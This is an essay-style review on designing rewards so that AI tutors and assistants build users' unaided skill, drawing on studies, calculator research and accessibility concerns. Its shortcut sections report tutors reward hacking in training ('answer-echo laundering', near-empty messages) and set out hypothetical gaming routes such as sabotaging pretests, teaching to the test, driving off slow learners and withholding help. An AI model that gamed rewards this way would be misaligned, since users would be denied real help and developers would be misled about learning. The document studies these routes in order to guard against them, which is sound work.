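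A tutor trained on one kind of student may also learn habits that suit only that kind of student. *PEARL* (2026) names poor control over simulated students as one of the main obstacles to training tutors, and proposes a simulator with separate settings for what students know, how they tend to think and how well they learn. It also rewards emotional support. The mathematics tutor was not rewarded for encouragement, and affirming comments remained rare, at about 2% of its actions. Another training method, *Sherpa* (2026), uses several types of student and checks the tutor's teaching at each turn, whereas the other two mathematics tutors are judged once, on the whole conversation.

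### Shortcuts that appeared in training

During development, Macina and colleagues saw their tutor find ways to exploit the reward. In one, which they called "answer-echo laundering", the tutor stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it. The program hid the tutor's message before the test, but the student's copy remained visible. The final rules fail any conversation in which the tutor gets the student to repeat material the tutor supplied.

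An analyst's assistant could do the same thing by dictating a query and asking her to type it out "for practice". If a later estimate of her skill relied on code she typed herself, the query would count as hers. A developer could guard against this by giving little or no credit for anything that closely matches the assistant's earlier messages.

In the other shortcut, the tutor sent messages with almost no content and earned reward as the student kept working and improved on its own. Under the final rules, a conversation also fails if the tutor never engages with the problem. The researchers read conversations themselves to look for other shortcuts.

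A developer could measure how much a tutor adds by running the same simulated student with blank replies. If the student gains 0.13 with blank replies and 0.25 with the tutor, the tutor should get credit for 0.12. Subtracting the blank-reply gain would make the reported results more accurate, but it would not change which of several conversations about one problem scored highest, so training would still need a rule against doing nothing.

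Rules of this kind can also make a tutor too cautious. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded a tutor for satisfying the judges but not for the student's solve rate, it leaked only 3.4% of answers. But the student's solve rate rose by just 7.6 points, compared with 11.3 points before the tutor had any training.

### Shortcuts that real users would make possible

Rewards based on real people would allow other shortcuts. The possibilities below follow from the arithmetic but were not observed in the experiments above.

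An assistant rewarded for normalised gain could increase its reward by lowering the user's starting score. A user whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has a normalised gain of 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.50. If the assistant gives the first test and words it so confusingly that she scores only 0.2, the same final score produces a gain of 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, even though she has learned nothing more. A school judged on its pupils' progress between two tests has the same incentive to let the first one go badly.

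Macina and colleagues prevented this by measuring the student's starting score before any conversation and never showing it to the tutor. With real users, someone other than the assistant should set and mark the first test. A developer can also compare final scores between randomly assigned groups, which requires no starting score.

If the developer repeats the calculation every month, an assistant could increase its total reward by letting skills decline and then restoring them. This is possible even if the first score is fixed, because each final score becomes the next starting score. Suppose a user falls from 0.7 to 0.5 in one month and returns to 0.7 in the next. Under the formula used for the mathematics tutor, the fall subtracts 0.2 from the reward and the recovery adds 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, for a net gain of 0.2. The training runs avoided this because they scored every conversation separately.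 With plain differences, as in the drone coach's reward, the fall and the recovery cancel out.

Another shortcut is to teach only what the test covers. Suppose the analyst needs ten SQL skills and scores 0.3 in each, but the monthly probe covers only two. If the assistant raises those two to 0.9 and ignores the rest, the probe shows a normalised gain of 0.86. Across all ten skills, her average rises from 0.30 to 0.42, a normalised gain of 0.17. The mathematics tutor's test has a milder form of this weakness, since each new problem needs the same method as the one before it.

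The best protection is to choose each probe at random from the full range of the person's work, so that the assistant cannot predict it. The developer should also leave some kinds of task out of the reward and occasionally test the person on them. If scores rise on the rewarded tasks but stay flat on the others, the assistant is probably teaching to the test.

An assistant could also score well by favouring people who learn quickly. Suppose 50 users each gain 0.4 and another 50 each gain 0.1, for an average of 0.25. If half of the slower group leave because the assistant frustrates them, and the developer averages only those who remain, the figure rises to 0.30, even though nobody has learned more and 25 people no longer have the assistant's help. A reward for passing a probe creates a different bias. The assistant gains most by helping users who are close to passing and almost nothing by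 helping those who are certain to pass or far behind, just as a school judged on its pass rate gains most by helping pupils near the pass mark.

In simulation, a program can prevent this by comparing conversations that involve the same problem and the same type of student, as *Sherpa* does, so that a tutor gains nothing from being given an easier student. With real users, the developer's calculation should include everyone who started, even those who left, and the developer should try to test those who left too. Reporting results separately for people who started with low scores would show whether they are falling behind, which the average could hide.

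The simplest shortcut is to withhold help. If the assistant refuses to explain how to join two tables, the analyst may spend the morning working it out or ask a colleague. If she then passes her probe, the assistant gets the reward. Comparing her with similar users who had ordinary help would show whether the refusal had taught her more. Even if it had, a reward based only on what she can do alone would leave out the lost morning and the list her manager was waiting for.

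## When does a reward for unaided performance conflict with a reward for task completion?

An assistant could raise unaided scores just by withholding help, so a sensible reward also has to include task completion. The two aims conflict when the help that completes the most tasks now differs from the help that best prepares the user to work alone. How much this matters depends largely on how many tasks the user will later do without the assistant.

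### The break-even point

Suppose the analyst has 20 queries to write over the next few months and can get either full or faded help. The numbers are invented.

| Help | Tasks finished | Unaided success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40% |
| Faded | 16 of 20 (80%) | 75% |

Fading costs three finished tasks. In return, every later task that she does alone is 0.35 more likely to succeed. The number of such tasks that makes up the loss is:

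Break-even = tasks lost now / gain per later unaided task = 3 / 0.35 ≈ 8.6

After eight unaided tasks, full help is still slightly ahead, with an expected total of 22.2 finished tasks against 22.0 for fading. After nine, fading is ahead by 22.75 to 22.6.

This assumes that the kind of help she had earlier doesn't affect how well later tasks go with the assistant, so only her unaided tasks make a difference. If she works alone one week in ten, she will take nearly two years to do nine unaided tasks. The assumption could be wrong, because someone who can write a query herself may notice when the assistant's query adds up the wrong column. Fading would then produce a net benefit sooner.

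The calculation also assumes that the advantage of 0.35 lasts. It could shrink if she forgets what she learned, or if she would have picked up the skill anyway once she had to work alone. If it shrinks by 10% after each unaided task, the break-even point moves from 9 tasks to 19. If it shrinks by 12%, the total gain stays below three tasks, so fading never breaks even.

A reward that stops at the end of each conversation doesn't count the analyst's later work without help. It averages 0.95 for full help and 0.80 for faded help, so training favours full help by the same margin whether the analyst will later write nine hundred queries alone or none.

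*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which an algorithm selects information for a person who learns from repeated decisions. The algorithm can select information that suits what the person knows now, or give her chances to learn that take longer to improve her decisions.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) calculates how the best choice changes with the number of cases left. With 14 or 30 left, the best first step was always for the person to work independently. With one or five left, it was best for the AI to lead the next case if it had led the earlier ones, but if the person had worked independently, it was usually best for her to continue. The calculation gave no value to skill remaining after the final case, so there was little reason to build any in the last few.

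Across 30 cases, a policy that looked ahead and tracked the person's mastery scored 0.351 more than one that took the best immediate result each time, but only 0.008 more than the best schedule fixed in advance. In this model, nearly all the benefit came from looking ahead rather than from adapting to the individual. The circuits trial, where adaptive fading beat a fixed schedule, does not contradict this, because nobody had shown that the fixed schedule was the best one available.

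### When the conflict grows or disappears

If the analyst will have the assistant for every later query, fading means three fewer completed tasks and no later gain in tasks completed, so full help is better on this measure.

High stakes are an argument against fading only where mistakes do more damage during practice than they will later. Suppose each failed query also does damage worth ten finished tasks, perhaps because it sends customers the wrong bills. Fading causes three more failures during practice, so the loss rises from 3 tasks to 33. If her later mistakes do no such damage, she needs 95 unaided tasks to break even. If they are just as damaging, the gain from each later unaided task also rises elevenfold, from 0.35 to 3.85, and the break-even point is 9 again. She could avoid much of the damage during practice by using a copy of last month's data.

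The benefit of withholding advice also depends on what people can do alone. *When not to help* (2025) models an AI that chooses when to advise a person over a long collaboration. Well-timed advice usually did better than constant advice, but the difference was smaller when people working without AI were less reliable on tasks they would otherwise find easy.

Some help may teach without lowering success. If a third kind of help finished 95% of the analyst's tasks and left her with an unaided success rate of 75%, it would match full help on task completion and beat it on unaided performance, so the two rewards would not conflict. The required explanations in the programming study came close to this. Participants still finished the application, and more of them could repair a bug alone afterwards, but the work took longer. A reward based on the finished application would penalise the explanations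 only if it also penalised delay. When this kind of help preserves the quality of the work, the remaining conflict is often about the user's time.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

A firm can easily check a finished query, but not whether the analyst will be able to write one next month. Economists have studied the same problem in how employers pay workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Similarly, factory workers who earn a fixed amount per item may produce more but take less care of the machines. The analyst's skill can be neglected in the same way as the machines, because the firm can count her lists every Monday but may not notice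 her skill declining.

In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks. Suppose the employer can measure only one of two tasks. If one leaves out an adjustment for the risk that unreliable measurements impose on the worker, their formula for the best rate of pay comes down to:

Best reward = value of the measured work − value of the unmeasured work it displaces

For example, suppose a unit of measured work is worth 10 and displaces 0.6 units of unmeasured work worth 12 each. The best reward is 10 − 0.6 × 12 = 2.8, much less than 10. If the unmeasured work were worth 20 a unit, the best reward would be −2, so the employer should discourage the measured work.

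Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure part of the job well. In their example, a builder renovates a home. The owner can see whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. A bonus for finishing on time would draw all the builder's effort away from detail, so the owner should not offer one.

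The same reasoning suggests that a strong task-completion reward can train an assistant to stop teaching, even if nobody intends it. However, the proof assumes a builder who is willing to do some work without a bonus, and reinforcement learning has no equivalent. If every answer earned the same reward, training would have no basis for changing the assistant's behaviour. A developer can weaken the completion reward, but she still needs some measure of what users learn if she wants the assistant to teach more than it already does.

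### Ways of combining the two rewards

The developer could combine the rewards in four simple ways, but each can fail. To compare them, suppose the developer can also choose light fading, with which 88% of tasks are completed and users then succeed 55% of the time unaided.

**A weighted sum.** The developer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and calculates:

Reward = (1 − λ) × completion rate + λ × unaided success rate

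With the figures above, full help earns the highest reward when λ is below 0.30, and faded help does when λ is above it. Choosing λ means guessing how often the user will later work without the assistant. A λ of 0.5 suits someone who will do one task alone later for every task she does now, but it is too high for someone who will always have the assistant. If the developer uses the same λ for everybody, some users get too much help and others too little.

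A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise. Light fading does not earn the highest reward at any value of λ. It comes closest at λ = 0.30, where it earns 0.781 and the other two each earn 0.785. Proximal State Nudging, the driving method meant to avoid the trade-off, also uses a weighted sum of task reward and learnability, so the choice of weights still determines how much of one the program gives up for the other.

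If the firm sets a minimum standard that at least 85% of each user's tasks must succeed, the developer can look for the method with the highest unaided success rate among those that meet it. That method is light fading. If the minimum is 95%, only full help qualifies. An assistant can also meet the standard by withdrawing help only on steps the analyst can already do. For example, it could write the join itself every week and ask her only to type the name of a table. Hardly any tasks would fail, but she would learn very little.

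The developer can instead set a minimum unaided success rate of 50% and choose the method that meets it and finishes the most tasks, which is again light fading. However, it is hard to measure whether a user meets a minimum. Suppose the minimum is 70% and a user's true success rate is also 70%. On ten probes, she will get six or fewer right about 35% of the time by chance, and the assistant will then cut her help even though her skill meets the minimum. The rule also allows any loss of skill above the minimum, so the analyst's experienced colleague could fall from 95% to 70% before it had any effect.

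In training, a developer often enforces a minimum by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model falls below it. If the penalty is too small, the model can earn more reward by falling below the minimum, as with the penalty for mathematics tutors that gave away answers.

Developers could give an assistant two modes, training a working mode for task completion and a learning mode for the user's unaided performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports this kind of division. They find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another.

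That works in a school if one teacher can cover basic skills and another can cover creative thinking at a different time of day. The analyst's Monday query is harder to divide, because it is both the work her manager wants and her only practice. If she uses the working mode every Monday, the learning mode will have no effect on her, however good it is. Liu and colleagues expect measures aimed at users, such as Socratic assistants and limits on use, to help only slightly, because users will still be tempted to hand work over.

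### Training help for accuracy and for learning

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested a weighted sum with people. Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises for that person. For each question, a program could offer no help, an explanation without an answer, a recommended answer with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The simulated AI recommended the wrong answer to more than a quarter of the questions.

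The researchers first gave 142 people largely random kinds of help and recorded their answers. They then used the records to calculate a reward for each choice of help:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the person answered the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they later answered a test question on the same concept correctly without help. The records included the tests, so the program could use a later result to score each piece of help. Training with λ at 0 produced an accuracy policy, optimized only for the current answer, while setting λ to 1 produced a learning policy. The researchers trained separate versions for people who reported being more or less inclined towards effortful thinking.

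In an experiment with 316 new participants, the two policies compared as follows.

| Participants' inclination towards effortful thinking | Answers with help available | Later answers without help |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | No significant difference | Better with the learning policy |
| Higher | Better with the accuracy policy | No significant difference |

In each group, one policy did better on one measure without a significant loss on the other, so neither group showed a trade-off between the two.

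A second experiment, with 964 people, also tested a combined policy with λ at 0.5. The accuracy policy again improved answers given with help, this time in both groups. But unaided scores did not differ significantly among the six kinds of support, so the learning policy's earlier advantage did not reappear. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that participants had too little practice to learn from, because the practice questions had been cut from 21 to 15 to make room for more tests. They also note that their explanations gave facts about exercises but did not teach participants to weigh a person's goals against that person's preferences.

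The combined policy did not differ significantly from the accuracy policy on accuracy or from the learning policy on learning. The accuracy result is encouraging because the estimates were fairly precise. But the learning result is only weak evidence that the combined and learning policies teach equally well, since the experiment could not distinguish any of the policies on that measure.

One finding resembles a conflict between the two rewards. Among people less inclined towards effortful thinking, those who got only explanations learned more than those who also got recommendations, but they made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. Both differences were only just statistically significant, but they suggest that help that teaches more can also lead to more mistakes while people are learning.

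The accuracy policy could withhold the AI's wrong recommendations because the program had information on whether each one was right. No real assistant has this advantage, and the researchers acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic. The experiments are still useful evidence that accuracy is easier to train for than learning, because every question provided data on accuracy, while only a few test questions, all in the same short session, provided data on learning.

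### Empowerment and unaided skill

Another proposal is to reward an assistant for leaving people in control. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) defines empowerment as the influence a person's actions have on what happens later. When a programmer types a line anyone could have predicted, it carries little information about the finished program. The researchers therefore trained an assistant to write the predictable text and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

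To find the stopping point, a language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of a programmer's text. The method multiplies these probabilities and keeps the longest stretch whose product stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.0625. The running products are 0.9, 0.72, 0.36 and 0.036, so the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

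In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an ordinary one that made suggestions of limited length. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary assistant. Participants accepted a larger share of its suggestions (8.1% against 6.2%) and deleted less of what they accepted. In a simulation, another language model played the programmer. When helped by one small assistant model, the simulated programmer solved 17% of the problems before the assistant's training and 28% after it.

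The study shows that programmers liked an assistant that interrupted less and guessed less, but it didn't measure whether using the assistant made them better at programming without it. Participants worked alone for 25 minutes before trying either assistant, but had no unaided test afterwards. They also worked on the same problem throughout.

Empowerment may not work as an independence reward for beginners. In the analyst's query, a language model can predict the line that joins customers to orders, so an assistant rewarded for empowerment would tend to write it for her. She would still choose the dates and regions, but she could already do that in English. An experienced programmer loses little when software writes routine code like this, but a beginner has yet to learn how to write it.

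One of the researchers' measures of success lowers a correct program's score according to how much text the programmer had to read and write, with each unit written counting five times as much as each unit read. This makes sense for someone who wants to finish quickly, but it penalizes someone who wants to learn for practicing.

### Agents that work alone

So far, the analyst has taken part in every query, even if she only pasted it in. An AI agent could do the whole Monday job by itself, writing and running the query, checking the totals, drawing a chart and emailing her manager. She would then have no step to practise, and the agent would have to hand part of the job back before it could fade its help by leaving steps for her to complete.

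Handing work back to the user removes much of what makes agents attractive. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes agents that fix bugs, update software and write new features. Letting them use tools without human intervention frees the developer to do other work, and some people advocate running several at once. If the analyst's agent finishes its part in ten minutes and then waits fifteen more while she writes a join, she has to interrupt her other work and the report arrives later.

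The report may also contain mistakes. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of its jobs, and the user gets the returned step right 80% of the time. If nothing corrects her mistakes, the success rate falls to 76%. A task-completion reward for the whole job would therefore train the agent never to return a step. The agent could avoid most of this loss by also doing the step itself, hiding its answer from her, and then comparing the two. The finished report would then be as reliable as before, and her attempt would also serve as a probe of her unaided performance, but she would still lose the fifteen minutes.

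The user would also get little practice. If a job has 30 steps and the agent hands one back to her at random each week, she will practise each step about once every seven months. A developer would have to pick a few skills worth keeping and hand those steps back far more often.

Asking people to approve an agent's work is not a substitute for having them work unaided. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that, among developers who use coding agents, those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they had approved code they did not fully understand. This is a correlation, but it suggests that extra requests from an agent could lead to more hurried approvals. Woollaston and colleagues similarly warn that students give superficial answers to get past a teaching system's prompts for reflection.

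Current work on adjusting an agent's independence has a different aim. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns how much oversight the user wants from their edits, corrections, approvals and refusals, and adjusts how much it does alone. Unlike a tutor, who does less as the learner's skill grows, such an agent can do more as the user's trust grows. If the analyst approves everything because she cannot judge it, her approvals look the same as those of an expert who has checked the work.

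For long jobs, a developer also has to decide which unaided skill to reward. The analyst might take several days to do by hand what an agent does in an hour, and she may never need to. She is more likely to need to catch a wrong total before her manager acts on it. Testing whether she can write the query would not measure that directly, so the developer could instead put a known error into a copy of an old report and see whether she finds it.

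## When should help stay, and who should decide?

Fading does little for the analyst if she will always have an assistant. People rely all their lives on tools that nobody expects them to outgrow. Pea gives stairs, chairs and aeroplanes as examples. Each lets people do something they could not do unaided, and none is designed to teach them to do it without the tool.

### Scaffolds and permanent tools

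Support that stays is part of what Pea calls "distributed intelligence", in which people get work done together with their tools and with one another. For example, nobody asks a scientist who studies global warming with visualisation software to manage without it. Pea argues that fading is out of the question in many activities that depend on computers, because people could not do them at all without the technology. He jokingly imagines a personal computer designed by educators who insisted that its support fade until users could work without it.

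Pea proposes deciding whether to fade support by weighing the risk of losing it against the effort of learning to do without it. The answer depends on how reliably people can get the support, and in 2004 he expected always-on internet access to change that answer. For the analyst, the risk may be small. An outage that cut off her assistant would probably cut off the database too, so knowing SQL would not help her. But it would help if the firm cancelled its subscription, or if she applied for a job that required SQL.

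A second difficulty is that a tool can change the task. Pea agrees with Sherin, Reiser and Edelson that the more a tool changes the task, the harder it is to say whether a person is "doing the same thing" with and without it. The analyst has to describe the list precisely with or without an assistant, including whether "last week" covers the weekend and whether cancelled orders count, but without one she also has to write the SQL. A reward based only on her SQL could fail to measure her ability to describe what she wants.

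Whether the same help with queries is a scaffold or a permanent tool depends on the user, since a student of databases needs to outgrow it and someone in sales does not. Pea does not think all support should stay. He criticised research on software for science lessons for not reporting what pupils could do once the support was gone, and suspected that some pupils were repeating forms of reasoning that the software's menus had supplied. But people also build supports for themselves, such as a file of old queries with notes on what each one does. He thinks fading may be irrelevant for these, and even calls it "somewhat Puritanical".

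### Calculators in school

Schools have had to decide whether the calculator is a scaffold or a permanent tool. The worry is that pupils who can use one will not learn arithmetic. According to The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up*, the US National Mathematics Advisory Panel cautioned in 2008 that calculators would impair fluency to the degree that they kept arithmetic from becoming automatic. Researchers can test for such harm by letting some pupils use calculators in lessons and then giving a test without calculators.

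*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviewed two meta-analyses of calculator use in mathematics teaching, covering 133 studies between them. On calculation tests that banned calculators, pupils who had learned with them scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than other pupils in the 1986 analysis and 0.02 lower in the 2003 one, which is practically no difference. On tests that allowed calculators, they scored 0.64 higher in the 1986 analysis and 0.32 higher in the 2003 one. Calculators therefore raised assisted performance without, on average, lowering unaided performance. Both analyses also found small gains of about 0.2 standard deviations in problem solving.

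American fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old, are an exception to the average. In seven studies, those who had learned with calculators did 0.15 standard deviations worse without them than those who had not. In international comparisons, countries that left calculator use unrestricted had lower attainment at about that age but higher attainment among pupils four years older, though countries also differ in many other ways. Hodgen and colleagues conclude that primary pupils should not use calculators every day and that secondary pupils should have freer access.

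The evidence on weaker pupils is mixed. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, combined 53 studies and found that pupils of low ability improved at pencil-and-paper work after using calculators. The 1986 analysis had found a small, statistically non-significant loss among low attainers. Ellington and Hodgen et al. both report too little data on retention to draw conclusions, so the studies mostly show what pupils could do soon after the lessons.

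How teachers used the calculator also mattered. A project in England gave pupils calculators throughout primary school, but also taught them to break numbers down for mental arithmetic and expected them to decide responsibly when to use a calculator. In a follow-up study, these pupils understood arithmetic better and were more fluent than a comparison group. Although nobody had faded the calculator, they also used it less often, having learned another method.

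This is good evidence that pupils can have permanent access to a tool and still be able to work without it, at least when their school goes on teaching the skill. It is weaker evidence about AI assistants. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out which numbers to add, but an assistant will also choose the numbers. In the Turkish school trial, students who could ask for whole solutions did worse in the exam.

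### Assistance for disabled people

Some help should stay because its purpose is access. A blind database analyst, for example, may use a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud. If it described a little less each week, she would learn nothing about databases and would lose the tool she needs to do her job.

Sometimes one person needs both help that fades and help that stays. A man recovering from a stroke might practise walking with a robot that gradually reduces its support, then use a wheelchair to get to work. Fading suits the walking practice because he is trying to recover an ability, while the wheelchair lets him save his energy for other things. A label such as "stroke patient" or "beginner" isn't enough to tell which kind of help a person wants at a given moment.

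An assistant that faded its help by default could easily withdraw help that a user still needs. Suppose a woman with dyslexia dictates letters and has the assistant correct the text. After a month of good letters, the assistant might estimate that she no longer needs corrections and start leaving errors for her to find. She could prevent this by disclosing her disability, but she should not have to disclose it to get the help she asked for. Her needs may also change from day to day with tiredness or pain, so a good week is weak evidence that she can manage without help the next week.

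### The objection from autonomy

The same problem arises for anyone who only wants a finished document. Someone who asks for a letter has not agreed to a lesson in writing letters. If the assistant leaves the last paragraph blank, it makes her spend time on a goal she did not choose. The drone-racing coach also had a different goal from its learners, but they had joined a study of coaching. Leaving gaps without explaining why would be worse, because the user could not object to a policy she did not know about.

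Even researchers who want to prevent deskilling accept part of this objection. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) write that a complete answer directly serves people who want to finish a task, such as drafting an email or filling in a tax return, but becomes a problem when the user wants to learn.

One reply is that people misjudge what they are learning, as the Turkish students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did. The analyst may likewise choose complete queries because she believes she is picking up SQL by reading them. This is a good reason to tell her what she is and isn't practising, but it doesn't justify withholding the query if she knows she is learning little and still wants the list.

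Another reply is that someone who knows no SQL may not notice errors. For example, if the database holds two addresses for one customer, a careless join can list each of that customer's orders twice, so that an order for £100 appears as £200. Her mistake may also harm others, including customers who get the wrong bill, so she cannot settle the matter just by saying that she doesn't want to learn. But this argument supports teaching her to check queries, which may not require being able to write them. Dataconomy's *Anthropic extends Claude's learning mode to all users* (2025) describes a similar division of work for programmers, who may write less of the code but learn to judge how the parts fit together and which need more work. The firm could also compare her totals with those in its accounts, which would catch the doubled order without any training.

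A user can also agree in advance to be taught at times when she would rather not be. In January, the analyst might tell the assistant to give her hints on Mondays unless she says that a list is urgent. When she asks for the whole query in March, the assistant can remind her of the arrangement without imposing a goal of its own. She still needs a way out, because she could not foresee every deadline in January. If a single click ends the arrangement, she may come to use it every week, as some students click straight through to the bottom-out hint. But a difficult exit would hold her to an agreement she no longer accepts. Requiring a short reason, such as "the meeting is at ten", would be a reasonable compromise.

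### Feedback with unrestricted help

If the problem is that people misjudge their learning, an assistant could keep giving whatever help they request and also tell them how they are using that help. Maier and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 704 adults in the UK. Participants practised on ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones without help. In the groups with AI, the assistant offered guidance by default and gave the complete answer to anyone who explicitly asked.

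The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One had no AI and one had only the assistant. A third had the assistant and, after each practice problem, received feedback that described how they had used it, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding. The feedback did not tell them how much help to ask for. A fourth group had the assistant and earned points for correct answers: 10 if they worked alone or with guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. The fifth group had the assistant, the feedback and the points.

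| Group | People | Complete answers requested | Practice score | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Points | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

The main analysis compared the two groups that had feedback with the two that had AI but no feedback. On the unaided test, the feedback groups averaged about 66% and the others about 60%. Feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a complete answer to a problem and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. Both results were statistically significant on the one-sided tests the researchers had chosen in advance, but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on two-sided tests.

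The people who had feedback did about as well as those who had practised without AI. Feedback may have prevented a loss, but the experiment did not clearly show that using the assistant alone caused one. The group with only the assistant scored three points below the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly for a complete answer kept most people practising. Fewer than 40% of the assistant-only group ever asked for one, whereas most of the participants with an assistant in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment had mainly sought answers. If that explanation is right, an assistant could prevent some of the harm just by offering guidance first and giving the answer only on request.

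It is less clear that feedback works by correcting people's judgement. Before the test, participants predicted how many problems they would solve, and those who had received feedback were not significantly more accurate. Feedback did seem to interrupt the habit of requesting complete answers. After requesting one, people without feedback requested another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. Those who received feedback may have been responding to a reminder, or to the sense that someone was keeping count, without understanding their own learning any better.

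The points did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve unaided scores, but they did make people less likely to use the assistant at all. A designer who merely penalizes asking for help may therefore discourage useful questions as well as requests for answers.

The test came straight after practice, so the study didn't measure skill a month later, and no group had help that faded. Participants also had a reason to heed the feedback because they knew they would be tested without the assistant, whereas the analyst has no such test. Still, this kind of feedback respects her choice more than withholding answers does. Maier and colleagues suggest that after an assistant solves a fifth similar problem in a week, it could point out the step the user has not been practising and offer a few exercises on it. She could decline the exercises and keep the answer.

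### Who chooses the kind of help

AI companies mostly leave the choice to the user, who can turn on a learning mode. OpenAI launched one, called study mode, in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that the mode ran on written instructions for the model to favour guiding questions, hints and checks of understanding. It used questions and earlier chats to adjust lessons to the user's level, and users could switch it off mid-conversation. OpenAI planned to track progress across conversations but had not yet added this. A later OpenAI help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, describes memory of a user's goals, preferred style of explanation and past topics, but no estimate of mastery and no rule for reducing help as skill grows.

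Anthropic opened a similar option to all users of its assistant Claude in August 2025. According to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*, it guides people with questions, and they can turn it off at any time. Maier and colleagues say that Google's Gemini Guided Learning and the OpenAI and Anthropic modes emphasise guiding questions and support for the learner's reasoning. These accounts describe a different style of help, but adjusting an explanation to a beginner differs from withdrawing it as she improves. A user who wants fading could ask for it in her instructions. Dataconomy reports that Anthropic also let developers build their own learning modes in Claude Code, its programming tool.

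Letting users choose answers the objection from autonomy, but it reaches only people who think to turn the mode on. The assistant could instead ask users what they want. Maier and colleagues suggest that when someone pastes in a homework problem, the assistant could explain the relevant idea and then ask whether they want to try the problem or see the complete solution. If it asked the analyst this every Monday, it would soon annoy her, and she would learn to give the quickest reply. It could ask once for each kind of task, remember the answer and ask again only if her requests changed.

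Schools have a stronger claim to decide for their students, because a course exists to teach a skill and other people rely on its certificate as evidence that the student has it. Some institutions with ChatGPT Edu, the version for education, can require study mode so that students cannot turn it off, although the requirement does not cover projects or customised versions of ChatGPT. Students can also open another chatbot, and study mode sometimes gives a direct answer, so a school that needs to know what its students can do alone still has to test them without AI.

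How much say an employer should have depends on the job. The analyst's firm might reasonably require her to learn enough to catch a doubled order. But it would be unfair to give her hints instead of complete queries and still expect the list by nine o'clock. If the firm wants her to have the skill, it should give her paid time to learn it.

Parents of teenagers have a milder option. iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with Study Hours* describes a schedule that lets a teenager or a linked parent choose hours when new chats start in study mode, with full access at other times. Teenagers who set the schedule themselves are making a simple form of the advance agreement described above. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* says educators should remain in control of AI in classrooms, and reports promising gains in student performance from the company's own early evaluation of tools like study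 mode. Independent trials that later test students without AI help would be better evidence.

iGeeksBlog reports that the same service for teenagers includes homework reminders designed to detect when a teenager is taking a shortcut and steer them into study mode. This kind of inference is harder to justify for adults, because a student and an office worker can type identical requests. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who ask for an SQL query want to learn, and that a program correctly identifies 80 of them. If it also misclassifies 10% of the other 900, it flags 90 people who only want the query, more than half of the 170 it flags in total. If the program offers a lesson, those 90 people spend a few seconds reading the offer, but if it withholds the query, they do not get what they asked for.

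For adults outside a course, these arguments favour an assistant that gives the requested help by default and uses what it infers about the user only to decide when to offer a lesson. The user can then refuse the lesson and still get the help without proving that she needs it.

### Practice for skills people already have

The analyst's experienced colleague needs periodic practice rather than fading help. Pilots who rely on automation do too, and aviation regulators recommend that they regularly practise flying by hand. They still use the automation on other flights.

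Suppose, with invented numbers, that the colleague writes 95% of his queries correctly when he is in practice, that this falls by 2 percentage points for each month without practice, and that one session restores it. To stay at 89% or above, he needs a session every three months. If each session takes an extra half hour, that is two hours a year. Writing all 52 Monday queries by hand would take an extra 26 hours.

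Real skills do not decline so evenly, and a single session may not restore them. The colonoscopy study could not show how often doctors would need to practise to keep their skill. But the sessions can also test the colleague's skill. If he does badly after three months, he can practise again sooner, and if he does well several times in a row, he can wait longer. This applies the contingent rule to the timing of practice without changing his everyday help. The assistant can check each query after he has finished, so that a mistake does not reach anyone else.

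He should also choose carefully what to practise, because routine queries are the ones he is least likely to have to write in an emergency. If the firm expects him to step in when the assistant's totals are wrong, he could practise on old reports with known errors instead.

Passengers cannot check a pilot's skill before boarding, and they would suffer if it had declined, so regulators have good reason to take an interest in how pilots practise. Patients are in a similar position with their doctors. The colleague's firm could require practice for the same reason if it depends on him to find errors that nobody else would notice, and it should then count the sessions as working time. If nobody else depends on his SQL, he can reasonably decide to let the skill decline.
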